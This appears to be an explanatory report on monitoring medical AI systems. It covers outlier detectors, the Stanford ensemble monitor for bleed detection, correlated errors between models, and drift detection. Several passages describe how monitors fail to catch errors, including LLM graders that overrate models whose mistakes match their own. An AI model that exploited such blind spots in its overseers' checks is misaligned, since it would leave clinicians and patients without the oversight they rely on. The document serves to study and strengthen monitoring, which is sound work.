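If 108 of the 1,000 held-out scans score 4.4 or more, scan A has a p-value of 109/1,001, or about 0.11. If none reaches 40, scan B has a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Flagging every case with a p-value of 0.05 or less flags, on average, no more than 5% of familiar cases. This holds for any score and any distribution of the data, as long as the new case and the held-out cases come from the same population. The method needs only the scores and the held-out cases, but the held-out cases must still represent the hospital's normal patients.

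The guarantee limits false flags on familiar cases but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches outliers. Converting scores into p-values leaves the order of the cases unchanged, apart from ties, so a score that separates outliers poorly will still do so after conversion. The 5% limit is also an average over all validated patients. If 5% of them have had brain surgery, a monitor could flag every one of those patients and nobody else and still stay within the limit.

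### Density models that rate outliers as likely

A generative density model estimates p(x), how probable an image x is among those from the validated domain, and the monitor flags images for which p(x) is low. The density model doesn't use the primary model, so a hospital could train one on its own scans and run it beside a black-box product.

These models can give outliers higher values than the images they were trained on. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) describes two well-known cases. Models trained on pictures of clothing assign handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles do the same with pictures of house numbers. A monitor that flags low values would do worse than chance on these pairs.

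Researchers disagree about the cause. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that the most probable single image may not resemble a typical one. For example, if 1,000 independent measurements are normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable combination is all zeros. Yet nearly every real sample lies about 32 units away from it, because small deviations add up. On this view, a monitor should flag images whose probability is unusually high or unusually low.

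Zhang and colleagues reply that sampling from photographs of animals and vehicles would never produce a house number, so its true probability is zero and the model has estimated it badly. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* plausibly explains the failure of one popular type of density model, which learns how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the picture shows. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend a different remedy, the likelihood ratio, which compares an image's probability under the familiar data with its probability under some model of the outliers. This makes sense statistically, but somebody has to decide what the outliers are like. The evidence in these disputes comes mainly from small everyday pictures, so it shows that density models can fail badly but not how often they would fail on scans.

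### Results on medical images

The broadest medical comparison is *OpenMIBOOD*, a retrospective test of 24 detectors on 14 public datasets. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one classifier to sort cells on tissue slides, one to name instruments in gallbladder surgery, and one to separate brain MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near outliers included other types of cancer, other kinds of surgery, and brains with tumours or strokes. The obvious outliers included bowel polyps and eye surgery for the instrument classifier, and scans of hearts and abdomens for the brain classifier.

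The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling outliers from familiar images:

| Detector | Cells, near | Cells, obvious | Surgery, near | Surgery, obvious | Brain, near | Brain, obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
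| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Distance-based scores clearly beat output-based scores on these images, but no ranking should give a hospital much confidence about its own case. The one-layer Mahalanobis distance was excellent on brain images and poor on cell images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it let through about half of the near outliers on average. On everyday photographs, output-based scores tended to do better than distance-based ones, so those rankings didn't carry over to these images.

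The surgery results also show that a detector may miss an outlier that is obvious to a person. The one-layer distance did no better than chance on polyps and eye operations, though it had some success with unfamiliar instruments. Output scores missed the polyps partly because the model has a "no instrument" class, and it assigned polyp images to that class with more confidence than it had on familiar frames.

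Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the many-layer version's promising scores may mislead. It combines distances from every stage of the network, including the early stages that respond to colour and edges, so it is very good at detecting a change of equipment. When only the slide scanner changed, it had an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.59 for the one-layer version. But it did much worse on slides from the familiar scanner and institution that showed a different type of tumour, the closest match in the benchmark to a rare disease on a familiar scan. It also learned how to weight the stages from examples that included outliers, and the researchers tuned the other detectors on near outliers too. A hospital would have no such examples of an unknown disease.

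The high scores on brain scans call for similar caution, because the tumour and stroke scans came from different collections than the healthy ones. A detector may have scored well partly by detecting differences between the collections.

Detectors have done very well in newer tests on obvious outliers. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested a two-stage detector on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, including photographs and X-rays. The detector classified 99 of the 100 correctly, and its only error was to flag an MRI scan as an outlier. It missed none of the 50 outliers, but with so few, its true miss rate could still be 6%. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI images, which would be harder to detect.

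### What no detector can do

Better engineering should improve these figures, but two theoretical results rule out a universal detector.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, there are outliers it can't separate from familiar cases. A score reduces an image, which can have millions of pixels, to one number, so very different images can share a value. If a new source of images has the same spread of scores as the familiar one, the monitor will flag both at the same rate at any threshold. A score that does separate these two sources will still miss other outliers. Developers therefore have to say which outliers their monitor is meant to catch.

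They also show that when the same image could come from either source, perfect detection is impossible even with complete knowledge of the familiar data. Medicine has many such cases. If a scan of a rare disease in its early stage looks exactly like a healthy scan, no measurement of the scan will reveal the disease.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar cases and must learn both to classify them and to reject everything else. If a share α of future cases are outliers, its overall error is:

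R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

R_in is the monitor's error rate on familiar cases, and R_out is its error rate on outliers. The problem is learnable if, with more training data, an algorithm's error gets as close as one likes to the best achievable for every combination of familiar cases and outliers under consideration. No algorithm can do this for every possible combination, because familiar cases and outliers can overlap. If a scan could belong to either group, the monitor should accept it when outliers are rare and reject it when they are common, but training data without outliers contain no information about α, the proportion of outliers.

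Fang, Li and colleagues also find conditions under which the problem remains unlearnable even without the overlap. Their positive results need narrower assumptions, which hold for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. This matches the gap in benchmark results between obvious and near outliers. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

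Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). Under the usual definition, a problem is learnable only if some fixed amount of training data is enough for every situation. If the amount can vary with the situation, several of the negative results become positive. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer, but a hospital wouldn't know in advance whether it needed a thousand scans or ten million.

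### Unusual does not mean wrong

Even a perfect outlier detector might catch few of the primary model's errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans are outliers, and that the model is wrong on 10 of these and on 38 of the 950 ordinary scans. The detector flags all 50 outliers, catching 10 of the model's 48 errors and raising 40 false alarms. Although the model is five times as likely to be wrong on an outlier as on an ordinary scan, the detector misses the 38 errors on ordinary scans.

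Those figures are invented, but real detectors have the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based detectors were better than output-based ones at finding outliers in medical images, but worse at finding wrong answers. Adding a feature-based detector could even reduce the accuracy of the predictions that remained. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies reporting that methods designed to find outliers are generally weaker at finding errors. The low scores in the table are therefore a weaker reason to reject the maximum softmax probability. A low value is a poor sign that a scan comes from outside the validated domain, but a reasonable sign that the model is uncertain between two diagnoses.

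In the skin images, purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, so the most harmful colours were not reliably the easiest to detect.

A clinician also cannot learn from the score what is odd about a flagged case. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors on small everyday photographs. The detectors separated several kinds of outlier from familiar images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. A radiologist who receives a scan with a high score may therefore not know whether to look for a metal implant, a processing fault or a rare tumour.

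A careful hospital would want a clinician to decide for an untested kind of patient, even if the model might be right, because nobody has measured how often it is right on such patients. This is a good reason to defer patients whom the label excludes. It is a weaker reason to defer a patient who meets every condition on the label but has an unusual score, because the monitor is then adding a limit that no regulator or developer set. The hospital would need evidence that the score predicts errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing systems on outliers and ordinary errors together, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know than the result of either test alone.

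### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors are badly designed even for finding outliers, because they don't measure the probability that a case comes from a different source than the training data. Distance-based detectors measure whether a case has atypical features, and detectors based on output scores measure whether the model is uncertain between the classes it was trained on.

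Their simplest example is a network that learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs were almost the same as those for cats. Training had not required the network to represent the difference. A model trained only to separate bleeds from clean scans may likewise have no features that represent a tumour.

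To find out how much of the problem a better score could solve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers, which a real detector can't do. The classifier still couldn't fully separate difficult outliers from familiar images, and its AUROC was more than 5% below the maximum even with the largest network they tried. Using only the most informative feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the outliers to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

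Common remedies have drawbacks. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of sample outliers reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. Improving the primary model can also weaken the detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that as classifiers became more accurate, outlier detection first improved and then declined, because some training methods that raise accuracy also push familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. A hospital should therefore retest its monitor whenever the vendor updates the model.

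*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and largely agrees with them, but it shows that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. In one benchmark, the supposed outliers included a class that the model had been trained on, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Such corrections do not help when the model never learned the relevant features.

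Researchers disagree more sharply about images that look different but show the same diseases, such as those from a new scanner. Li and colleagues suggest that many users would prefer a model that works on such images to a monitor that flags them. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting the change may matter more in medicine, where training data are scarce and hard to share. Their argument is stronger for a hospital that has bought a finished product, because the hospital can't retrain the model but can send the scans to a radiologist.

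Li and colleagues give a convincing reason not to expect guarantees from detectors. Detectors can still be useful, since distances computed from an ordinary classifier's features separated hearts and abdomens from brains almost perfectly. The argument is strongest against relying on a general detector for near outliers.

Training a detector on examples may work better for near outliers that a hospital can name in advance. To catch retinal laser scars, for example, a developer could train a small classifier on photographs of treated eyes. Li and colleagues tested this kind of approach on a network that separated keyboards from porcupines. They added an "unseen" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice. A laser scar detector would probably have the same limits, and could catch most treated eyes while missing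 a rare inherited retinal disease.

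## What does disagreement with independently built models reveal?

A hospital can check a model for errors by running other models on the same task and comparing their answers, which is more direct than looking for unusual scans. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, so the comparison is more useful the less often that happens.

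### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, apply this idea to bleed detectors with the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), the Stanford monitor mentioned earlier. They trained five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeding on head CT scans, using 18,370 labelled scans from a 2019 competition. During use, each of these sub-models answers yes or no for every scan, and the number that agree with the primary model determines how much confidence the radiologist should have in its answer:

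| Sub-models that agree | Primary model reports a bleed | Primary model reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Increased | Increased |
| Three or four | Similar | Similar |
| One or two | Decreased | Similar |
| None | Decreased | Decreased |

When confidence is decreased, the radiologist might set the AI's answer aside and read the scan as usual. The Stanford group chose these thresholds with advice from radiologists, after examining the primary model's accuracy at each level of agreement. They apparently used the same scans for this and for the test, so the thresholds could work less well on other scans.

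The test was retrospective and used 2,919 head scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The main primary model was a black-box commercial product with FDA clearance. Its results were:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five sub-models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five agreed with it and on 35% of the rest, so agreement did help predict whether it was right. The breakdown by type of answer implies that the product found only 783 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, and had a specificity of 96%. Missed bleeds made up 532 of its 592 errors.

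Fang and colleagues also analysed 281 scans to find out what made the models agree. When a bleed was present, its size mattered most. In scans without a bleed, the main factors were brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the head. The scanner's manufacturer and settings were not among the leading factors, but all the scans came from one institution. EMM therefore seems to measure mainly how hard a scan is to read. That helps to find errors, but the analysis doesn't show that EMM would detect a scan from outside the validated domain.

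### The effect of prevalence

The group resampled the scans to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5% to see how EMM would perform where bleeds are rarer. They assumed that radiologists would correct every error EMM flagged. For scans that the product called positive, accuracy rose in relative terms by 4.7%, 11% and 38%, with false alarm rates of 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. For negative calls, the gains were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false alarm rates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%. The group compared these gains with the false alarm rates and concluded that warnings about negative calls are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence.

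It is misleading to compare these gains directly with the false alarm rates. Each gain is relative to the product's accuracy on one type of call, while the false alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. Converting both into approximate counts per 1,000 scans gives a different picture:

| Scans with a bleed | Wrong "bleed" calls flagged | Correct "bleed" calls flagged | Missed bleeds flagged | Correct "no bleed" calls flagged |
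|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 9 | 23 of 121 | 11 |
| 150 | 10 | 5 | 11 of 61 | 13 |
| 50 | 11 | 1 | 4 of 20 | 14 |

At 5% prevalence, radiologists would make 14 unnecessary reviews to catch 4 missed bleeds. The Stanford group considers this a poor trade-off, but a hospital could reasonably accept it because a missed bleed can be fatal and a second look is fairly quick. A more serious weakness is that the other 16 missed bleeds trigger no warning, because EMM warns about a negative call only when all five sub-models report a bleed. The group also tried a looser rule for negative calls, but it led to more unnecessary reviews.

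It is also unclear which settings would have a prevalence of 30%. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* links the benefit for negative calls to emergency departments. But in the hospital's own count, reported by Fang and colleagues, prevalence was about 35% among inpatients, 9% among outpatients and 6.5% among emergency patients. On those figures, the warnings would help most on inpatient wards.

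### When all six models are wrong

The 138 scans on which the product and all five sub-models were wrong are the most worrying, because EMM would have increased the radiologist's confidence in a wrong answer. Every model missed a bleed on 117 of them. These joint failures make up 23% of the product's errors. The Stanford group reports them as 4% of cases, which is their share of all scans.

Truly independent sub-models would almost never all be wrong on a scan that the product got wrong. Even if each were wrong on 40% of those scans, all five would be wrong on only about 1% of them (0.4⁵). To reach 23% by chance, each would have to be wrong on about 75% of those scans, and so would share most of the product's errors.

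Shared training data may be part of the explanation. The sub-models differ in design, but all were trained on the same competition scans, and the product may have been too. The group also tested EMM on an open-source detector, with similar results. For that test, they trained the detector on one half of the competition scans and EMM on the other. The two training sets did not overlap, but they came from the same collection.

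In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues add that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race, but give no figures. They think the likely causes are too few training scans from some groups, or differences between the training and test patients. If the primary model's developer also had too few scans from those groups, the monitor would be weakest for the patients who most need it.

Each new task also requires its own labelled data. EMM got better at detecting errors with more sub-models, up to four or five, and with more training data, though the benefit levelled off at about 10,000 scans. To monitor a detector of blood clots in the lung, a hospital would have to start again with thousands of labelled chest scans. Language models can extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, which would make labelling cheaper. But radiologists who have seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistakes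 in their reports, and a monitor trained on those reports could learn the same mistakes.

### An earlier monitor based on monthly distributions

Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, tested a simpler form of the idea. They took three commercial products that look for consolidation on chest X-rays, which is a part of the lung filled with fluid or pus. They treated one product as the main model and the other two as support models. Instead of comparing the answers for each X-ray, they compared the distributions of the products' scores over a month, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

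JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / M(x)]

P and Q are the two products' distributions, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and increases as they become less similar. The method assumes that a main model whose scores resemble those of the support models is accurate.

For the retrospective test, Venugopal and colleagues used 3,993 X-rays from one clinic. Until May 2020, the divergence between the main model and the first support model stayed between 0.09 and 0.14. In June, during the first wave of COVID-19, it rose to 0.27, above their limit of 0.2. But the divergence between the main model and the second support model fell from 0.52 to 0.17. They suggest that the second support model had been reporting consolidation too often, and that the pandemic made more of its reports correct. Because they had no confirmed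 diagnoses, they couldn't tell whether the main model had become less accurate.

Comparing distributions can also miss disagreement completely. If two products each give high scores to 10% of patients, but to different patients, their distributions can be identical. EMM avoids this by comparing answers for each scan, which also lets it defer individual cases. The older method has a practical advantage, since a hospital can buy support models instead of collecting labelled data and training its own. However, the vendors may charge for every image.

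### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that a primary model and a single monitor are each wrong on 5% of 20,000 scans, so each makes 1,000 errors. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5% of the scans, which is 0.25%, or 50 scans. The monitor disagrees with the primary model on its other 950 errors and so catches them. The general formula is:

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

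Here p and q are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 when they are independent and, for models with equal error rates, 1 when they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, which is 525 scans. The monitor now misses more than half of the primary model's errors:

| Out of 20,000 scans | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
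|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 50 | 525 |
| Primary model's errors caught | 950 | 475 |
| False alarms | 950 | 475 |
| Error rate when the models agree | 0.3% | 2.8% |

False alarms also fall by half, because more of the monitor's errors now coincide with the primary model's. A hospital that chose the monitor with the fewest alarms would therefore choose the worse one.

Models can have correlated errors even if their developers shared no data, code or staff. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 scans are so faint that each model gets half of them wrong, which accounts for 500 of its 1,000 errors. Even if chance alone decides which faint scans each model gets wrong, both will be wrong on about 250 of them, plus about 13 of the other scans. The monitor would then miss 26% of the primary model's errors, instead of 5%.

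A hospital can estimate the correlation if it has cases with known diagnoses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In this formula, c_obs is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. In the right-hand column of the table, c_obs is 95.25%, but c_exp is already 90.5%, so the error consistency is 0.0475 / 0.095, or 0.5. When two models have the same error rate, as here, error consistency equals the correlation ρ.

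### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When a question has several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert a monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

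The share of errors a monitor misses depends on how often it is also wrong when the primary system is wrong, and how often the two then give the same wrong answer. If the monitor is wrong on half of the primary system's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the errors. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the monitor would miss the full 50%.

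Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders generally overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others and also found that graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

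In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, hospitals that use the strongest available models for both the primary system and the monitor may end up with two models that make similar mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even more overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 real events, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. This figure probably overstates how much reasoning the models share, since unpredictable events surprise everybody. Forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The models are also at least two generations out of date, and the questions were not medical.

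There is less medical evidence, but it is somewhat more encouraging. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. Few of the mistakes were made by every model or avoided by every model, so the models do differ in their medical errors. But some pairs of models could still share most of their errors.

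A monitor can also agree with the primary system because it tends to give the same answer whatever the input. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Models often located the relevant passage but gave the same verdict on both notes. Some tended to report errors in one language and find none in another. A monitor that passes nearly every note will agree with a good primary system most of the time, but this agreement is almost meaningless. Testing the monitor on such pairs would expose this problem, which an overall agreement rate would hide.

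### Which differences between models help?

Buying the monitor from a different company is the easiest precaution, but it seems to have a small effect. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy and, where known, design. Different companies may also sell the same model under different names. A product from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

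Changing the architecture, the basic design of the network, helps by a similar amount. In the larger set of models, a shared architecture added nearly 8 points to the rate of identical errors. Goel and colleagues concluded from a preliminary analysis that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model design, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Image classifiers showed the same problem earlier. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that classifiers developed for one well-known benchmark agreed far more than their accuracy alone would explain.

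Different training data should help most when errors come from gaps in the data. If the vendor's model was trained on few scans of children, a monitor trained at a children's hospital could catch errors that five networks trained on adults would share. This is plausible, but neither the Stanford test nor the language model studies isolated the effect of training data. Different data also won't help with a bleed too faint to detect even with more training examples.

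Checking a model with a different type of method is the most promising remedy in principle, because the two methods' errors have different causes. A rule that checks a prescription against the patient's kidney function cannot misread a scan or invent a symptom, although it can fail if the blood result is missing. For imaging, a language model can compare the detector's answer with the radiologist's written report. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues) assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as a monitor for a commercial bleed detector in a retrospective study of 332,809 head scans from 37 American practices. A check against the report comes too late to defer the scan to a clinician, but it can reveal repeated errors.

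A monitor that uses a different method may also be less accurate. In the example of 20,000 scans, suppose the hospital switches from the monitor whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the primary model's to one whose errors are independent but twice as frequent, occurring on 10% of scans. The new monitor catches 900 of the primary model's 1,000 errors instead of 475, but it also raises 1,900 false alarms instead of 475. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the errors are and how much time clinicians have.

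Clinicians differ from models as checkers because fatigue and memorable recent cases affect clinicians but not models. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that language models trained on medical text may pick up clinicians' misleading habits of thought, and argues that hospitals must measure how much their errors overlap on the same cases. This takes a lot of labelled data. If the primary model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 labelled cases contain only about 50 errors. If the monitor repeats 25 of them, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%.

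## How can a slow loss of accuracy be noticed before outcomes are known?

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics use a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. When the risk is 10% or more, the model prompts the doctor to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the model began to miss more of the patients who went on to die. No single score would have revealed this decline, and the clinics had to wait six months to learn whether each prediction was right.

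### The Pennsylvania mortality model

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analysed a mortality prediction model's scores for 237,336 visits in 2019 and 2020. The model's sensitivity fell from 58.8% before the pandemic to 42.3% between June and December 2020. The share of visits it flagged fell from 34.7% to 28.2%, although the overall death rate was similar.

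Missing blood tests were probably part of the cause. The share of visits with no preceding test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the model predicted an average risk of 1.5% for those visits and 14.0% for the rest. If those two averages had been the same before the pandemic, the change in testing would have lowered the overall average by about 0.8 percentage points. The actual fall was 2.2 points, so missing tests may explain about a third of it. Parikh and colleagues also point to the rise in telemedicine, and acknowledge that patients' health may have changed in ways the study couldn't measure.

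KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that a routine technical check uncovered the problem. It describes the model as seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths, which is close to the fall in the share of visits flagged but far less than the 16.5-point fall in sensitivity. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Scores began returning to normal towards the end of 2020, when the six-month outcomes of the June visits became available. A monitor that relied on deaths would therefore have detected the problem just as it was fading.

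A monitor might miss a loss of accuracy if it tracks the wrong measure. The published version of *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) reports no marked decline in calibration or in overall discrimination, the ability to rank patients that AUROC measures. If most patients' scores fall together, their ranking hardly changes, but more scores drop below a fixed threshold. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar problem in models that predict death after surgery, where about 1% of patients died. The trade-off between finding deaths and raising false alarms became drastically worse, while AUROC barely changed in at least one type of model. A monitor should therefore track performance at the threshold that staff use.

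### Watching inputs and outputs

A hospital can see a model's inputs and outputs immediately. A two-sample test compares a recent batch of them with a batch from a period when the model worked well. Its null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same distribution, and it raises an alarm if the difference between them would be unlikely under that hypothesis. For a single quantity, such as a risk score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

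D = max_x |F_before(x) − F_after(x)|

F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. At Penn, about 65.3% of visits scored below the 10% threshold before the pandemic and 71.8% in the later period, so D was at least about 0.065. The clinics had about 2,300 visits in an average week. With two batches of that size, a D above roughly 0.04 is significant at the 5% level, so comparing one week in summer 2020 with an ordinary week could have revealed the change, although repeat visits by some patients make the test less reliable. The comparison wouldn't have shown whether the model was missing deaths or the clinics were seeing healthier patients.

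With millions of records, such tests pick up differences too small to matter. Divergence measures, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence described in the previous section, are useful because they estimate how large a difference is. Hospitals also have to allow for the number of tests they run, because a hospital that tests 100 inputs every week at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms a week.

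In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested three drift detectors on stored chest X-rays, using both a natural change, the arrival of COVID-19, and changes they created themselves. The detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics. They also found that tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its data, since the data can change without performance falling.

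*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), a later retrospective study, shows how input and output monitoring can mislead. It examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million veterans to predict who will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, the score's positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,000 false positives, but its sensitivity did not change notably. Most of the fall seems to come from lower prevalence, because the share of veterans who were admitted or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. With sensitivity and specificity fixed at their 2016 values, this drop alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 15%.

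A count of flagged veterans could not have revealed this, because the threshold selects the top 10% of scores every year. The average predicted risk would not have either, because it was 3.7% in both years. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, mostly during the pandemic, so an input monitor would probably have raised an alarm. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the suspect inputs, the drift was no smaller, so repairing those inputs in response to the alarm would have achieved little.

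### Watching performance with few confirmed cases

Confirmed diagnoses can show whether a model has become less accurate, but they take time to collect. Suppose a detector used to find 90% of cases and a hospital wants to know whether its sensitivity has fallen to 80%. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately:

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.8. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The formula gives about 69 positive cases. If the hospital sees 100 patients a day and 2% have the disease, collecting them takes about five weeks, plus the time to confirm the diagnoses. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 253 positive cases, or 18 weeks. Detecting a fall to 80% in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would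 take nearly a year.

The 69 cases must include those the detector missed, so somebody has to establish the diagnosis in all of the roughly 3,450 patients seen during those five weeks, including the ones it cleared.

A control chart plots a measure such as monthly sensitivity, with limits around its usual value, often three standard errors on either side. It is good at detecting large, sudden falls, but a small, lasting one can stay within the limits for a long time because the chart treats each month separately. A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) carries the evidence forward from case to case:

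S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from S₀ = 0

For each confirmed positive case, x_t is 1 if the detector missed it and 0 if it was found. The constant k lies between the acceptable and unacceptable miss rates, so the sum S_t tends to shrink when misses occur at the acceptable rate and grow when they occur at the unacceptable one. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h.

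For miss rates of 10% and 20%, a k of 1/7 works well. Multiplying everything by 7 turns the chart into a points system in which each missed case adds 6 points, each detected case subtracts 1, and the total never goes below 0. Starting from 0, a miss, two detected cases and another miss would give scores of 6, 5, 4 and 10.

Suppose the alarm threshold is 30 points. A detector that still misses only 10% of cases will trigger a false alarm about once in 920 confirmed positives, or every 15 months at two a day. A detector that has begun to miss 20% will trigger the alarm after about 61 confirmed positives on average, or about a month. This is slightly quicker than the 69-case test, and the hospital doesn't have to guess when the decline began. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but slower detection.

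Clinicians' ratings of an AI's reports may give a misleading estimate of its accuracy when confirmed diagnoses are not yet available. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the AI's reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of their ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that such figures are biased estimates of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others. If nothing is assumed about the unrated reports, the share of all reports that clinicians would have approved could be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

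A random sample avoids this problem. When a disease is rare, a hospital could check the diagnosis in every flagged patient and in a random tenth of the cleared ones, counting each missed case in that tenth as ten. This greatly reduces the work but makes the estimate of sensitivity less precise, because a few missed cases found by chance can change it a lot.

### Separate tests for data and performance

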